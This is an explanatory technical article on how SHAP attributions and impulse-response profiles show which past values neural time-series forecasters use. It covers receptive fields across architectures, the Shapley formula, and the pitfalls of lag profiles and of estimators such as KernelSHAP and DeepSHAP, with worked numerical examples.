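# What SHAP attributions and impulse responses reveal about how neural forecasters use past values

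## What does it mean for a forecaster to use a past value?

Time-series forecasting means predicting future values of a quantity, such as electricity demand or the volatility of a share price, from its past values. A neural forecaster is a neural network that takes a fixed stretch of recent values as input and outputs an estimate of the next one or the next several. It can have hundreds of thousands of weights, and reading them doesn't show which past values a forecast depends on. Analysts often use one of two methods to find out. SHAP (short for SHapley Additive exPlanations) divides a single forecast among the inputs. An impulse-response profile records how the output changes when one input changes and the rest stay fixed. The two methods can produce different results for the same network, partly because "depends on" has more than one meaning.

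### Windows, lags and errors

Suppose a forecaster takes three readings at a time from the daily series 12, 14, 13, 16, 15, 17, 16, 19. It first receives 12, 14 and 13 and has to predict 16. A day later it receives 14, 13 and 16 and has to predict 15. The full set of inputs for one forecast is the lookback window, here of length three. Each value in the window is a lag, counted backwards from the most recent. In the first window, lag 1 is 13, lag 2 is 14 and lag 3 is 12. The forecast horizon is the number of steps ahead that the forecast covers, here one. Many forecasters output a sequence of future values at once, which Albini, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Predictive Multiplicity*, call a forecast trajectory.

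The eight readings yield five windows with a known next value. Forecasts are usually scored by the mean squared error (MSE), the average of the squared differences between forecast and outcome. A forecaster that repeats lag 1 misses the five targets by 3, 1, 2, 1 and 3, which gives an MSE of 4.8. One that adds 1.5 to lag 2 misses every target by 0.5, which gives an MSE of 0.25.

MSE depends on the units of the series. Dividing it by the variance of the target removes this dependence and gives the normalised mean squared error (NMSE). The five targets have a variance of 1.84, so the two rules have NMSEs of 2.6 and 0.14. "Repeat lag 1" does worse than always guessing the targets' mean, which would give an NMSE of 1.

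Real series are harder to predict. In *Same Error, Different Function*, Cortesi, Crippa and colleagues (2026) trained networks to predict the next day's log volatility of S&P 500 shares from the previous 100 trading days. The target variance was 0.684 and the typical root-mean-square error was about 0.627, so the NMSE is roughly 0.57. More than half the variance is unexplained, even though daily volatility, unlike daily returns, is strongly autocorrelated.

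Autocorrelation is the correlation between a series and a copy of itself some number of steps earlier. In the toy series, it is higher at two steps (0.41) than at one (0.24) because the readings zigzag. Autocorrelation is computed from the data without training a model, so a chart of autocorrelations does not show which lags even a good forecaster uses. It also includes indirect links. Today's value may correlate with the value from two days ago only because both correlate with yesterday's. Partial autocorrelation removes the part that runs through the days in between, but it also does not show which lags a particular network uses.

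### How far back each architecture can reach

Albini and colleagues note that no class of forecasting model consistently beats the others, so several architectures remain in use. Cortesi and colleagues compare four architectures that connect past values to the forecast in quite different ways.

A multilayer perceptron (MLP) gives every position in the window its own weights. Each unit in the first layer forms a weighted sum of all the lags and applies a simple nonlinear function. With 512 such units and 100 lags, as in the volatility study, the first layer alone has 51,200 weights. Lag 100 passes through the same number of layers to reach the output as lag 1. The structure also doesn't encode that lags 1 and 2 are neighbours, so an analyst could shuffle the positions in the same way in every window, retrain the MLP from scratch and expect equally good forecasts.

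A convolutional network slides a short filter along the window and applies the same weights at every position. The kernel size is the number of values the filter covers at once. Designers can make the filter span more time without adding weights by spacing those values out, and the spacing is the dilation. According to *An Empirical Evaluation of Generic Convolutional and Recurrent Networks for Sequence Modeling* (2018), one layer extends the reach by (kernel size − 1) × dilation. Stacked layers add up, which gives the receptive field, the number of time steps that can affect one output:

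receptive field = 1 + sum over layers of (kernel size − 1) × dilation

A stack of dilated convolutions with kernel size 3 and dilations 1, 2, 4 and 8 has a receptive field of 1 + 2 × 15 = 31 steps. A value 32 steps back has no path to the output, so its influence is exactly zero.

The formula is easy to misapply. *Probabilistic Forecasting with Temporal Convolutional Neural Network* (2019) gives a receptive field of 16 for kernel size 2 and the same four dilations, which matches the formula with one convolution per dilation. But each block of the network contains two convolutions, and counting both nearly doubles the receptive field. Layers above the convolutions can also extend it. The volatility study's network has three convolution blocks with kernel size 8, which would give a receptive field of 22 lags with one undilated convolution per block. But the network then averages the results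 into 16 segments and feeds all of them to an MLP, so its forecast can depend on any of the 100 lags.

A long short-term memory network (LSTM) takes in the window one value at a time, oldest first, and carries a running state from step to step. At each step it multiplies the old state by a forget gate, a number between 0 and 1, and adds new material. *Multi-timescale Representation Learning in LSTM Language Models* (Mahto, Turek and colleagues, 2020) calculates how quickly the old material fades in a simplified case, where later inputs are zero and nothing feeds back through the network's own output. If the gate stays at f, a fraction f to the power n remains after n steps. For f = 0.9, about 0.12 remains after 20 steps and about 0.00003 after the 99 steps between lag 100 and lag 1. For f = 0.99, about 0.37 remains after the same 99 steps, so a small difference in the gate determines whether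 the oldest values in the window can matter.

Each element of the state has its own forget gate, and the gates respond to the inputs, so an actual LSTM can forget some information quickly and some slowly. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) puts the memory of a well-trained LSTM at several hundred steps. *A Brief Survey on the Approximation Theory for Sequence Modelling* (2023) analyses linear versions of recurrent and convolutional networks. In these versions, the recurrent network's dependence on the past is a sum of exponentials that extends indefinitely, while the convolutional network's dependence ends at a fixed distance.

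A transformer relates positions in the window to one another through attention. For each position, the network computes a weighted average of the content at all positions, with weights that sum to one. The weights depend on the values in the window and their positions, so they change from one forecast to the next. Attention connects every pair of lags directly. The network represents their order only through positional embeddings, which are numbers added to each input to mark its place. The volatility study's transformer averages over all positions before its final layers, so without positional embeddings it would give the same forecast for a window and a scrambled copy of it.

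### Reach is not use

All four networks in the volatility study can use any of the 100 lags, but training determines which ones they do use. Cortesi and colleagues argue that both the training algorithm and the architecture influence which lags a network uses.

Mahto and colleagues trained the same LSTM design on English text and on artificial text in which each word depends only on the word before it. They estimated each unit's memory span from its average forget gate. Although the reach was identical in both cases, the spans followed a broad distribution with a long tail on English and clustered in a narrow band on the artificial text.

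A simple way to test whether a forecaster benefits from older values is to lengthen its lookback window, retrain it and see whether the error falls. The results vary by model. In *TA-SparseMG* (2026), extending the window from 96 to 720 steps cut the average MSE over six benchmark datasets from 0.354 to 0.287, or about 19%. In *Augmented Invertible Koopman Autoencoder for long-term time series forecasting* (2025), by contrast, none of the transformers tested improved steadily as the window grew, even though they had access to the additional lags.

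A longer window can help a forecaster even when the series has a short memory. In *Why Do Time Series Models Need Long Context Windows?*, Butera, De Felice and colleagues (2026) generated 1,000 series, each from its own nonlinear rule, in which the next value depended on the last two values plus noise. A small recurrent network trained on a single series came close to the lowest possible error with a window of two. A single network trained on all 1,000 series needed a far longer window, because the additional lags carry information about which rule produced the series. Butera and colleagues also prove that if the next value depends on the last P values, and those values are not enough to identify the rule, then a single forecaster trained on many such series cannot reach the minimum error with a window of only P.

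They looked for the same effect in two pretrained forecasters, Moirai2 and TimerXL. They gave each model the latest 24 values and a block of older values from the same series, with a two-week gap between them. On most of the four real datasets, enlarging the older block improved accuracy in much the same way as enlarging an ordinary window. The networks in the volatility study are also pooled forecasters, each covering all the shares. If such a network depends on lag 60, that is weak evidence that volatility has a 60-day memory, because lag 60 may simply help to distinguish a volatile share from a calm one.

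### Three meanings of "use"

Asking whether a network uses lag 5 can mean asking whether the output changes when lag 5 changes (sensitivity), how much of the difference between a particular forecast and the average forecast comes from lag 5 (contribution), or whether lag 5 makes the forecasts better (accuracy).

A linear model with two lags is enough to pull these apart. Suppose a series with mean 0 and variance 1 follows the rule

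next value = 0.8 × lag 2 + noise,

where the noise has variance 0.36. Lag 1 has no bearing on the next value, and under this rule lags 1 and 2 are uncorrelated. Suppose too that a forecaster, after training on too little data, has ended up with

forecast = 0.5 × lag 1 + 0.4 × lag 2.

| | Lag 1 | Lag 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity: change in the forecast per unit change in the lag | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Contribution on a day when lag 1 is 0.2 and lag 2 is 1.5 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
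| Average size of the contribution over many days, for normally distributed values | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Accuracy: rise in MSE when the lag's mean replaces its actual value | −0.25 | +0.48 |

The forecaster's MSE is 0.77. Of this, 0.36 is noise that no forecaster could remove, 0.16 comes from too small a weight on lag 2, and 0.25 comes from the spurious weight on lag 1. Fixing lag 1 at its mean lowers the MSE to 0.52, while fixing lag 2 at its mean instead raises it to 1.25. Lag 1 therefore ranks second by accuracy, although it ranks first by sensitivity, and using it makes the forecasts less accurate. The ranking by contribution depends on the day. Lag 2 contributes more on the day in the table, but on a day when lag 1 is 2 and lag 2 is 0.5, lag 1 contributes 1.0 and lag 2 only 0.2.

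Averaging over many days ranks lag 1 first again, because both lags vary equally and only their weights differ. Analysts often scale such averages to sum to one and plot them by lag, which they call a lag profile. Here the profile would be 0.56 for lag 1 and 0.44 for the other lag, so the larger value would belong to the lag that makes the forecasts worse.

Real software produces the same pattern. Molnar, König and colleagues (2020), in *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models*, fitted boosted decision trees to 20 random features and a target unrelated to them. The model overfitted, relying on several features that matched the target only by chance, and SHAP attributed part of its predictions to those features. Permutation importance, the rise in error after shuffling one feature's values, showed none of the 20 to be relevant on test data. Both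 results are correct, because the model relied on those features even though they were useless for predicting the target in new data.

Researchers blur this distinction too often. *Impact Range Assessment (IRA)* (You, Tulpan and colleagues, 2026) describes both SHAP and permutation importance as measures of "predictive strength", which the random-feature experiment shows to be wrong for SHAP. IRA itself measures sensitivity. It sweeps one input from its lowest to its highest observed value and records the range of the output. On Californian house prices, sweeping the average number of rooms changed an MLP's prediction by an average of $3.4 million, whereas the largest average change for random forests or boosted trees was about $300,000. Sensitivity depends heavily on how far the input moves, and a long sweep can reach regions of the input space where the network had few training examples.

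To measure how much a past value improves accuracy, the calculation has to include the actual outcomes. *Forecasting in the Fog* (2026), a study of machine learning in macroeconomic forecasting, computes SHAP values only on observations outside the training sample, because a feature can look important when the model has exploited noise in that sample. This is good practice, but it would change nothing in the two-lag example, where lag 1 contributes as much on new days as on old ones. Borup, Goulet Coulombe and colleagues (2022), in *The Anatomy of Out-of-Sample Forecasting Accuracy*, include the outcomes by dividing the out-of-sample loss among the predictors. They separately compute each predictor's importance for the predictions, then score how well the two rankings agree.

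An analyst can measure a lag's effect on accuracy by corrupting its values and keeping the trained network, as in the table, or by training a new network without that lag. The two results can differ. If a neighbouring lag carries much the same information, the new network may be almost as accurate as the original, even though the original relied heavily on the removed lag.

The impulse-response profile measures how sensitive the forecast is to each lag, varied one at a time with every other lag held at its mean. SHAP measures how much each lag contributes to each individual forecast, and the SHAP lag profile averages the sizes of those contributions. Analysts usually apply both methods to forecasters without using the actual outcomes, so neither measures whether a lag makes the forecasts more accurate.

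## How does SHAP divide a forecast among the lags?

Suppose a forecaster outputs the larger of the last two values, max(lag 1, lag 2). If lag 1 is 2 and lag 2 is 1, the forecast is 2. With both lags at a baseline of 0, the forecast would be 0. SHAP divides this difference of 2 between the lags. Moving lag 1 from 0 to 2 raises the forecast by 2 if lag 2 is still at 0, but only by 1 if lag 2 has already moved to 1. Moving lag 2 from 0 to 1 raises the forecast by 1 if lag 2 moves first, and by nothing if it moves second. SHAP averages over the two orders, which gives lag 1 a credit of 1.5 and lag 2 a credit of 0.5.

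### The Shapley formula

This averaging rule comes from cooperative game theory, which studies how players can share what they produce together. Lloyd Shapley introduced the rule in 1953. In *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, Shapley (1967) describes players arriving one by one, with all orders equally likely. Each player's value is the average amount that the player adds on arrival. Jullum, Olsen and colleagues (2025), in *shapr*, trace the first use of the rule on model predictions to Štrumbelj and Kononenko in 2010. It became popular after Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*.

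For a forecaster with p lags, the lags are the players and the forecast is the payoff. The SHAP value of lag k is

φₖ = sum over all coalitions S without lag k of [ |S|! (p − |S| − 1)! / p! ] × [ v(S ∪ {k}) − v(S) ]

A coalition S is a set of lags treated as known, |S| is the number of lags in it, and v(S) is the forecast when only those lags are known. The first bracket is the fraction of all p! orders in which exactly the lags in S come before lag k. The second bracket is the change in the forecast when lag k joins S. With three lags, the weight in the first bracket is 1/3 for the empty coalition, 1/6 for each of the two coalitions with one other lag, and 1/3 for the coalition with both. The weights for each coalition size add up to 1/p. With 100 lags, coalitions of 5 lags therefore have the same total weight as coalitions of 95.

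A trained network needs a number for every input, so analysts replace each missing lag with a value from background data. The background can be one fixed set of values, called a baseline, or a sample over which they average the forecasts. This choice affects how much credit each lag receives. If the baseline in the opening example were 1 for both lags, the forecast would rise only from 1 to 2, and all the credit would go to lag 1. Using the mean of each lag as the baseline can also give a different result from averaging forecasts over a sample. If each lag is −1 or 1 with equal probability, independently of the other, the forecast at the mean is 0 but the mean forecast is 0.5.

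When the stand-ins for unknown lags come from a sample, marginal SHAP draws them without regard to the known lags, while conditional SHAP draws values that are likely given the known lags. The calculations below use marginal SHAP. A window of 100 lags has about 1.3 × 10³⁰ coalitions, so software approximates the sum over them with methods such as KernelSHAP and DeepSHAP.

### Which properties single out the formula?

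Shapley notes that this is the only rule that satisfies a few simple postulates. For a forecaster, they amount to the following:

- Efficiency: the credits add up to the forecast minus the baseline forecast.
- Symmetry: two lags that add the same amount to every coalition have equal credits.
- Null player: a lag that never changes the forecast has a credit of zero.
- Additivity: if a forecast is the sum of two models' outputs, each lag's credit is the sum of its credits in the two models.

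Efficiency lets analysts check that the SHAP values add up correctly. In the opening example, 1.5 and 0.5 add up to the 2 that needed explaining. The null-player property means that a value outside a convolutional network's receptive field has a marginal SHAP value of exactly zero. Additivity is convenient for ensembles because the SHAP values for the average of ten networks are the averages of their individual SHAP values.

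Lundberg and Lee derive the same formula from a slightly different set of properties. They replace symmetry and additivity with consistency, which means that if a model changes so that a lag adds at least as much as before to every coalition, the lag's credit does not fall. This guarantee is useful when comparing two networks.

Lundberg and Lee also tested whether people find the split natural. They told 52 people a story about three men who scored 5, 4 and 0 and together earned $5 because their best score was 5. SHAP divides the money into $3, $2 and $0. The most common human answer agreed with SHAP much more closely than with the competing methods. This support is modest because it suggests only that people find the split fair in one short story, and fairness between partners may not be what an analyst wants to know about a neural network.

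The uniqueness result holds only for a given set of players and payoff v, both of which the analyst chooses. Choosing a different background, set of players or payoff leads to another set of credits that still satisfies every property on the list.

### Linear forecasters

The formula simplifies a great deal when the forecaster is linear:

forecast = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₚxₚ

Here xₖ is the value of lag k and bₖ is its coefficient. Let mₖ be the mean of lag k in the background data. Take any coalition S without lag k. Every known lag j contributes bⱼxⱼ to the forecast, and every missing lag contributes bⱼmⱼ on average. When lag k joins the coalition, its own term changes from bₖmₖ to bₖxₖ and nothing else changes. The lag therefore adds the same amount to every coalition, and since the weights sum to one,

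φₖ = bₖ(xₖ − mₖ)

Lundberg and Lee give this result for linear models in general. *Feature Importance for Time Series Data* (Villani, Lockhart and Magazzeni, 2022) proves it for autoregressions, which are linear models that predict a series from its own past values. An econometrician would read the terms bₖxₖ directly off an autoregression, and SHAP only shifts them to measure deviations from the mean.

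In the toy series, the rule "add 1.5 to lag 2" gives a forecast of 15.5 for the first window (12, 14 and 13), while the average forecast over all five windows is 16.5. Lag 2 is 14 in this window and 15 on average, so its SHAP value is −1, which accounts for the whole difference between the two forecasts. The other two lags have SHAP values of zero. The constant 1.5 gets no credit because it is part of every forecast, including the average one.

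Villani and colleagues also give formulas for moving-average models, in which the next value depends on past random shocks. These formulas are less reliable. The proof replaces each shock with the difference between two consecutive values of the series, which is not true of moving-average processes in general. Consider a series with mean zero in which each value is a new shock plus 0.5 times the previous shock. The best forecast from a long history is

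0.5 × lag 1 − 0.25 × lag 2 + 0.125 × lag 3 − …

and the ordinary linear formula applies to these coefficients.

*Explainable Deep Learning for Price—Trade Dynamics* (Naviglio and Lillo, 2026) compares a neural network with a vector autoregression, a linear model that predicts each of several series from the past values of all of them. In the linear model, plotting a lag's SHAP values against the lag's values gives a straight line with slope bₖ. If the same plot for the network bends or scatters, the network has learned something that the linear model cannot represent.

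### From single forecasts to a lag profile

SHAP values describe one forecast at a time. To get a lag profile, an analyst computes them for many windows, takes absolute values, averages these for each lag, and scales the averages to sum to one:

profile of lag k = mean |φₖ| ÷ (sum over all lags j of mean |φⱼ|)

The absolute values have to come before the averaging because positive and negative credits can cancel out. In a linear model, if the explained windows have the same means as the background data, every lag's average credit is zero, even if its coefficient is large.

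If the series also varies by the same amount at every lag, a linear forecaster's profile is the absolute values of its coefficients, scaled to sum to one. In the two-lag example, this scaling turned the coefficients 0.5 and 0.4 into 0.56 and 0.44.

In their volatility study, Cortesi and colleagues also compute a separate profile for each of 13 repeated fits, then plot the median at each lag with a band for the interquartile range. The band shows how much the profile varies between random seeds. The medians need not sum to one, although each profile does. Some of the study's charts number the positions from the oldest value, so position 100 is the most recent.

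A profile is easy to read because it discards most of the information in the SHAP values, including their sign. For example, a forecaster that averages the last two values and one that takes half their difference both have a profile of 0.5 and 0.5, although the second lowers its forecast when lag 2 rises.

The same problem arises on real data. Naviglio and Lillo trained their network on the last 20 returns and signed trade volumes of Nasdaq shares, where a positive volume means that a buyer started the trade. The SHAP values were largest at lag 1 for both inputs, but recent buying raised the predicted return, whereas a recent positive return lowered it. A profile would show a tall bar at lag 1 for each input and hide this difference in direction.

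Averaging also hides how a lag's effect varies with context. In the same study, the effect of the last return depended on whether the last trade had moved the price. The network predicted that the price would continue in the direction of past trading if the last trade had left it unchanged, but predicted a weaker move or a reversal if the trade had moved it. A profile cannot show this dependence, and it cannot distinguish a forecaster that relies on lag 1 on calm days and lag 5 on turbulent days from one that always gives them equal weight.

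Rare effects are also hard to see because each bar shows an average. A lag that contributes 5 to the forecast on one day in a hundred, and nothing otherwise, has the same bar as a lag that contributes 0.05 every day, even though that one day may matter most in volatility forecasting.

Scaling the profile to sum to one hides how strongly the forecaster responds to its inputs. Coefficients of 0.05 and 0.04 produce the same profile as 0.5 and 0.4, although the smaller pair moves the forecast only a tenth as much. Scaling also breaks the consistency guarantee. Suppose retraining raises the coefficient of lag 1 from 0.5 to 0.6 and that of lag 2 from 0.4 to 0.8. The average contribution of lag 1 grows, but its share falls from 0.56 to 0.43. An analyst who compares only the profiles might conclude that the new model relies less on lag 1. Reporting the unscaled averages next to the profile would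 prevent this mistake, and a scatter plot of SHAP values against lag values would recover the sign and much of the context.

### Single lags, cells, windows or events

If a forecaster uses a single series, the obvious players are the individual lags. With several series, each variable's value at each lag is a cell, and each cell can be a player. Naviglio and Lillo's network has 40 input cells. *TempShap* (Zhao, Chelnokova and colleagues, 2026) forecasts temperature from 24 hourly values of each of 14 weather variables, which makes 336 cells.

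Researchers often merge cells into larger players, mainly to reduce the number of coalitions. WindowSHAP treats a block of consecutive time steps as one player. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Economic Time Series* (2025) describes a dynamic version that uses wide windows where the time steps matter little and narrow ones where they matter more. The review suggests using WindowSHAP on forecasts of sovereign default to see whether a model reacts to a year of gradual deterioration or to a shock in the last week. *DynSurvX* (2026), a method for explaining survival predictions, treats each pair of a variable and a time interval as one player.

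*TimeSHAP* (Bento, Saleiro and colleagues, 2020) can treat whole events as players. The paper applies the method to a recurrent network that detects bank account takeovers from a client's history of logins, transactions and other events. To switch off an event, TimeSHAP replaces all its features with their training averages. Because a history can be very long, the method first looks for a point before which events hardly matter. It splits the history into an older and a newer part, treats each part as a player, and computes their exact Shapley values from only four coalitions. It moves the split back in time until the older part's credit falls below a threshold, then groups all events before that split into a single player.

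For sequences that the network flagged as fraud, this pruning cut the history to about 10% of its length, and the most recent event contributed 41% of the score on average. The network therefore relied on more than the latest event, but made little use of the distant past. However, the pruning rule can overlook old events whose credits cancel out. Two events with credits of 0.2 and −0.2 would have a combined credit near zero, so the method would treat both as unimportant.

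Merging lags into a single player can change the credits even if nothing else changes. Suppose a forecaster adds 1 to its forecast when lag 1 is high and at least one of lags 2 and 3 is high. Today all three are high, and in the baseline none is. Lag 2 makes a difference only if it is added after lag 1 and before lag 3, which happens in one of the six possible orders. Lags 2 and 3 therefore get 1/6 each, and lag 1 gets the remaining 2/3. Now merge lags 2 and 3 into one window. The forecast rises only when both lag 1 and the window are present, so each gets 1/2. The window's credit is larger than the total of 1/3 that lags 2 and 3 get when they are separate.

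Shapley describes the same game as a market for gloves, in which only complete pairs have value. If one person has a left glove and two others each have a right glove, the owner of the left glove gets 2/3 of the value of a pair and the others get 1/6 each, because the left glove is scarcer. Two lags that can replace each other are like the two right gloves, so each can look unimportant even if the forecast depends on having one of them.

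Grouping lags into one player doesn't always change their total credit. A forecast can be broken down into the effects of single lags, the extra effects of pairs, and the extra effects of larger sets. The Shapley formula splits each joint effect equally among the players involved. If three lags have a joint effect, two of them receive two thirds of it as separate players but half of it as a merged player. Grouping doesn't change the total credit from effects that involve only one or two lags. Adding up the lags' separate credits therefore gives the group's credit for a linear forecaster, or for any forecaster whose lags interact only in pairs. For other forecasters it generally doesn't, and Zhao and colleagues point out that adding up the credits of a variable's cells does not recover the credit of the variable as a single player.

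*ShaTS* (2025), which explains models that detect anomalies in industrial systems, compares grouping the inputs before the SHAP calculation with adding up individual SHAP values afterwards. Grouping first needs only 44 credits, one for each sensor or actuator, however long the window is. Its computing time therefore stays nearly constant as the window grows, while that of the other approach keeps increasing. The two approaches can also produce different credits for the same sensor.

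*An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification* (2025) computes credits for segments of a series, then uses segment length to convert them to credits for individual time points that add up to the segment's total. If a segment of ten lags has a credit of 0.5, an equal division gives each lag 0.05, even if the model used only one of them. A flat stretch in the resulting credits may only reflect the segment's boundaries.

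### Dividing the error instead of the forecast

So far the payoff has been the forecast itself. An analyst can also use the forecast error as the payoff, which gives a Shapley version of the accuracy measure in the previous section. Zhao and colleagues define it, for each forecast and each step of the horizon, as

v(S) = −(actual value − forecast with only the lags in S known)²

Because of the minus sign, a higher payoff means a smaller error. The credits add up to the squared error with every lag masked (here, set to its training mean) minus the squared error with every lag known. On average over the coalitions, knowing a lag reduced the error if its credit is positive and increased it if its credit is negative.

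Prediction-based SHAP shows how much each lag raised or lowered a forecast relative to its usual level, and an analyst can compute it as soon as the forecast exists. Error-based SHAP shows which lags brought the forecast closer to the outcome and which pushed it away, so the analyst has to wait for the outcome. A negative prediction-based credit means only that the lag lowered the forecast, which may well have made it more accurate.

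For a linear forecaster with every missing lag at its mean, there is a simple link between the two. Let e₀ be the error (the actual value minus the forecast) with all lags masked, and e the error with all lags known. Zhao and colleagues show that the payoff then contains only effects of single lags and pairs. Splitting each pair's effect equally gives

error-based credit of lag k = φₖ × (e₀ + e)

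Take the day in the previous section's two-lag example when lag 1 is 0.2 and lag 2 is 1.5. The forecast is 0.7 and the prediction-based credits are 0.10 and 0.60. These do not depend on what happens next. The error-based credits do:

| Actual value | e₀ | e | Credit of lag 1 | Credit of lag 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.17 | 1.02 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | −0.4 | −0.01 | −0.06 |

In the second row, lag 2 has a negative credit, even though it is the only lag with real information about the next value, because noise pushed the outcome down that day. Noise often distorts error-based credits for single forecasts in this way, so they need averaging over many outcomes. In this example, the long-run averages are −0.25 for lag 1 and +0.48 for lag 2. The negative average shows that lag 1's coefficient is spurious, although prediction-based SHAP ranked it first.

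These averages equal the changes in MSE from masking one lag at a time, but only because the two lags are uncorrelated. Suppose instead that lags 1 and 2 are always identical, with mean 0 and variance 1, that the next value equals them, and that the forecaster averages them. Masking either lag raises the MSE by 0.25, while masking both raises it by 1. The two separate increases add up to only half of the total, whereas error-based SHAP gives each lag 0.5, which adds up to the full 1.

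Error-based credits can also be turned into a profile, but taking absolute values is more misleading here, because a lag that consistently makes the forecasts worse looks as important as one that makes them better by the same amount. Zhao and colleagues average the absolute credits to show when in the window a variable matters, but keep the signs when they rank cells for deletion. Averaging the signed credits instead would show which lags improve accuracy.

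## Can SHAP profiles be computed alike for every architecture?

The Shapley formula uses only a model's forecasts, so in principle it applies equally to an LSTM, a transformer or a linear regression. With 100 lags, though, there are 2¹⁰⁰ coalitions of lags, and a computer that evaluated a billion per second would need about 4 × 10¹³ years to finish. Analysts must therefore estimate the values, and an estimator that works for one architecture may be slow or invalid for another. If they use different estimators for two networks, the estimators can cause part of the difference between the profiles.

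A network with a single unit is enough to show how the main estimators work:

forecast = max(0, lag 1 + lag 2 − 1)

The function max(0, ·) is the ReLU, which the MLP and the convolutional network in the volatility study also use. Let lag 1 be 2 and lag 2 be 1, with a baseline of 0 for both. The forecast is 2 with both lags known, 1 with only lag 1 known, and 0 otherwise. Lag 1 adds 1 if it comes first and 2 if it comes second, so its exact SHAP value is the average, 1.5. Lag 2 adds 0 if it comes first and 1 if it comes second, so its value is 0.5.

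### Estimators that only need forecasts

Permutation sampling averages over a few random orders of the lags instead of all of them. For each order, the software starts with background values in every position, switches the lags to their actual values one at a time, and records how much the forecast changes at each step. It then repeats this in reverse order. If two lags have a joint effect, the lag switched second is credited with all of it, so averaging the two directions gives each lag half. One order run in both directions therefore gives exact SHAP values for any forecaster whose lags interact only in pairs.

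The computation grows quickly with the number of inputs. Hertel, Pütz and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable time-series forecasting with sampling-free SHAP for Transformers*, forecast a week of hourly electricity load from 2,184 inputs. With ten input orderings, each followed in both directions, and 100 background draws per coalition, explaining one forecast required 2,184 × 10 × 2 × 100 = 4,368,000 model calls and took about eight minutes.

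KernelSHAP turns the problem into a regression. It samples coalitions, computes the forecast v(S) for each, and chooses the credits φₖ that minimise

sum over sampled coalitions S of w(S) × [v(S) − φ₀ − sum over lags k in S of φₖ]²

With p lags, the weight is

w(S) = (p − 1) ÷ [number of coalitions of size |S| × |S| × (p − |S|)]

If the sample includes every coalition, the solution equals the SHAP values exactly. The empty and full coalitions have infinite weight, so software treats them as constraints, setting φ₀ to the baseline forecast and making the credits add up to the forecast minus φ₀.

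For 100 lags, the coalitions with one known lag have a total weight of 1, while those with 50 known lags have a total weight of only 0.04. The nearly empty and nearly full coalitions therefore get the most weight. A budget of 2,048 coalitions can cover all 200 with exactly one lag known or one missing, but not all 9,900 with two known or two missing. Villani and colleagues warn that for long windows the weights become too small for a computer to represent. At 100 lags, the smallest weight of a single coalition is about 4 × 10⁻³¹, which double precision can handle. The problem starts at around 1,000 inputs, and software can avoid it by drawing the coalition's size first and then its members.

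In the one-unit network, KernelSHAP minimises (1 − φ₁)² + (0 − φ₂)² subject to φ₁ + φ₂ = 2, which gives the correct credits of 1.5 and 0.5. If it sampled only the coalition with lag 1, it would minimise (1 − φ₁)² alone and give each lag a credit of 1. These credits are wrong but still add up to 2, so checking the sum is little help in judging whether KernelSHAP has used enough coalitions.

Sampling errors also tend to flatten a lag profile, which can make a network with short memory seem to use its whole window. Because the profile averages absolute values, errors in either direction make a small bar larger. Suppose lag 1 has normally distributed credits with a standard deviation of 1, while the other 99 lags have credits close to zero, each estimated with an error of standard deviation 0.01. Together, the 99 small bars are about as large as lag 1's bar, so lag 1's share of the total falls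 from nearly 1 to about 0.5.

Permutation sampling is less prone to this, because it gives a lag that never changes the forecast an attribution of exactly zero, as long as the background values stay the same before and after that lag is switched. In the journal version of their study, Hertel and colleagues applied several estimators to one transformer trained on artificial data with two pure-noise inputs. Permutation sampling gave the noise inputs almost no importance, while KernelSHAP gave them some.

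### DeepSHAP needs a rule for every layer

DeepSHAP is much faster because it uses the network's internal computations. It runs the network on the window to be explained and on one background window, and records how much each unit's value differs between the two. It then works back from the output and assigns each operation a multiplier. For a linear layer, the multipliers are the weights. For a ReLU, the multiplier is the change in its output divided by the change in its input. Chaining the multipliers gives one number per lag, and the lag's credit is this number times the difference between its actual and background values. DeepSHAP repeats this for every background window and averages the results.

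In the example, the ReLU's input rises from −1 to 2 and its output from 0 to 2, so the multiplier is 2/3 and the credits are 1.33 and 0.67. These credits sum to the output's change of 2 but differ from the exact SHAP values, so DeepSHAP can be inexact even when it has a rule for every layer.

If a rule is missing, the software may use the ordinary gradient instead. In the example, the ReLU's slope at the actual input is 1, so the credits become 2 and 1.

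| Calculation | Lag 1 | Lag 2 | Sum (should be 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact SHAP values | 1.50 | 0.50 | 2 |
| KernelSHAP, both one-lag coalitions | 1.50 | 0.50 | 2 |
| KernelSHAP, only the coalition with lag 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2 |
| DeepSHAP | 1.33 | 0.67 | 2 |
| DeepSHAP without a rule for the ReLU | 2.00 | 1.00 | 3 |

The sum check is therefore much more useful for DeepSHAP than for KernelSHAP, since it can expose a missing rule, which is easy to overlook. According to *Attribution Trickiness and DeepLiftShap Implementations*, in the documentation of the genomics library tangermeme, PyTorch versions usually keep a dictionary of the non-linear operations that need special treatment, and most hide this from the user.

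MLPs and simple convolutional networks consist mainly of linear layers and ReLUs, which suit DeepSHAP well. An LSTM multiplies gates by states, and a transformer multiplies attention weights by the content at each position. Both factors in these products depend on the input, so dividing the change in output by the change in input does not determine how much of the attribution each factor should receive.

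KernelSHAP avoids this problem, but it approximates the network with an additive model. *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* (Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues, 2024) criticises the use of such approximations in attribution methods for transformers. KernelSHAP remains valid because its regression converges to the SHAP values even when the additive model fits badly. However, networks with strong interactions may need more coalitions, so the same budget can be adequate for one architecture and too small for another.

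### Training a transformer to work with missing inputs

Hertel and colleagues avoid replacement values with SHAPformer, a transformer that can forecast from any subset of its input groups. To hide a group, the software sets that group's attention scores to minus infinity, which makes its attention weights zero. During training, each group has a 50% chance of being hidden in each example, so the network learns to forecast without it.

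SHAPformer treats each of the past seven days of load as one group and each other variable, such as temperature, as another. The 13 groups in the load data form only 8,192 coalitions, so the software can evaluate them all. An explanation took 0.6 seconds. Its forecast error was about 1% higher than an ordinary transformer's (265.9 against 263.1 MW), and training took 3.5 hours instead of about 15 minutes.

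The method can't explain a network already trained in the usual way. It also doesn't give a profile of single lags, because treating 100 lags as separate groups would again require evaluating 2¹⁰⁰ coalitions. Hertel and colleagues suggest sampling coalitions when there are many groups, and training other architectures with randomly dropped inputs.

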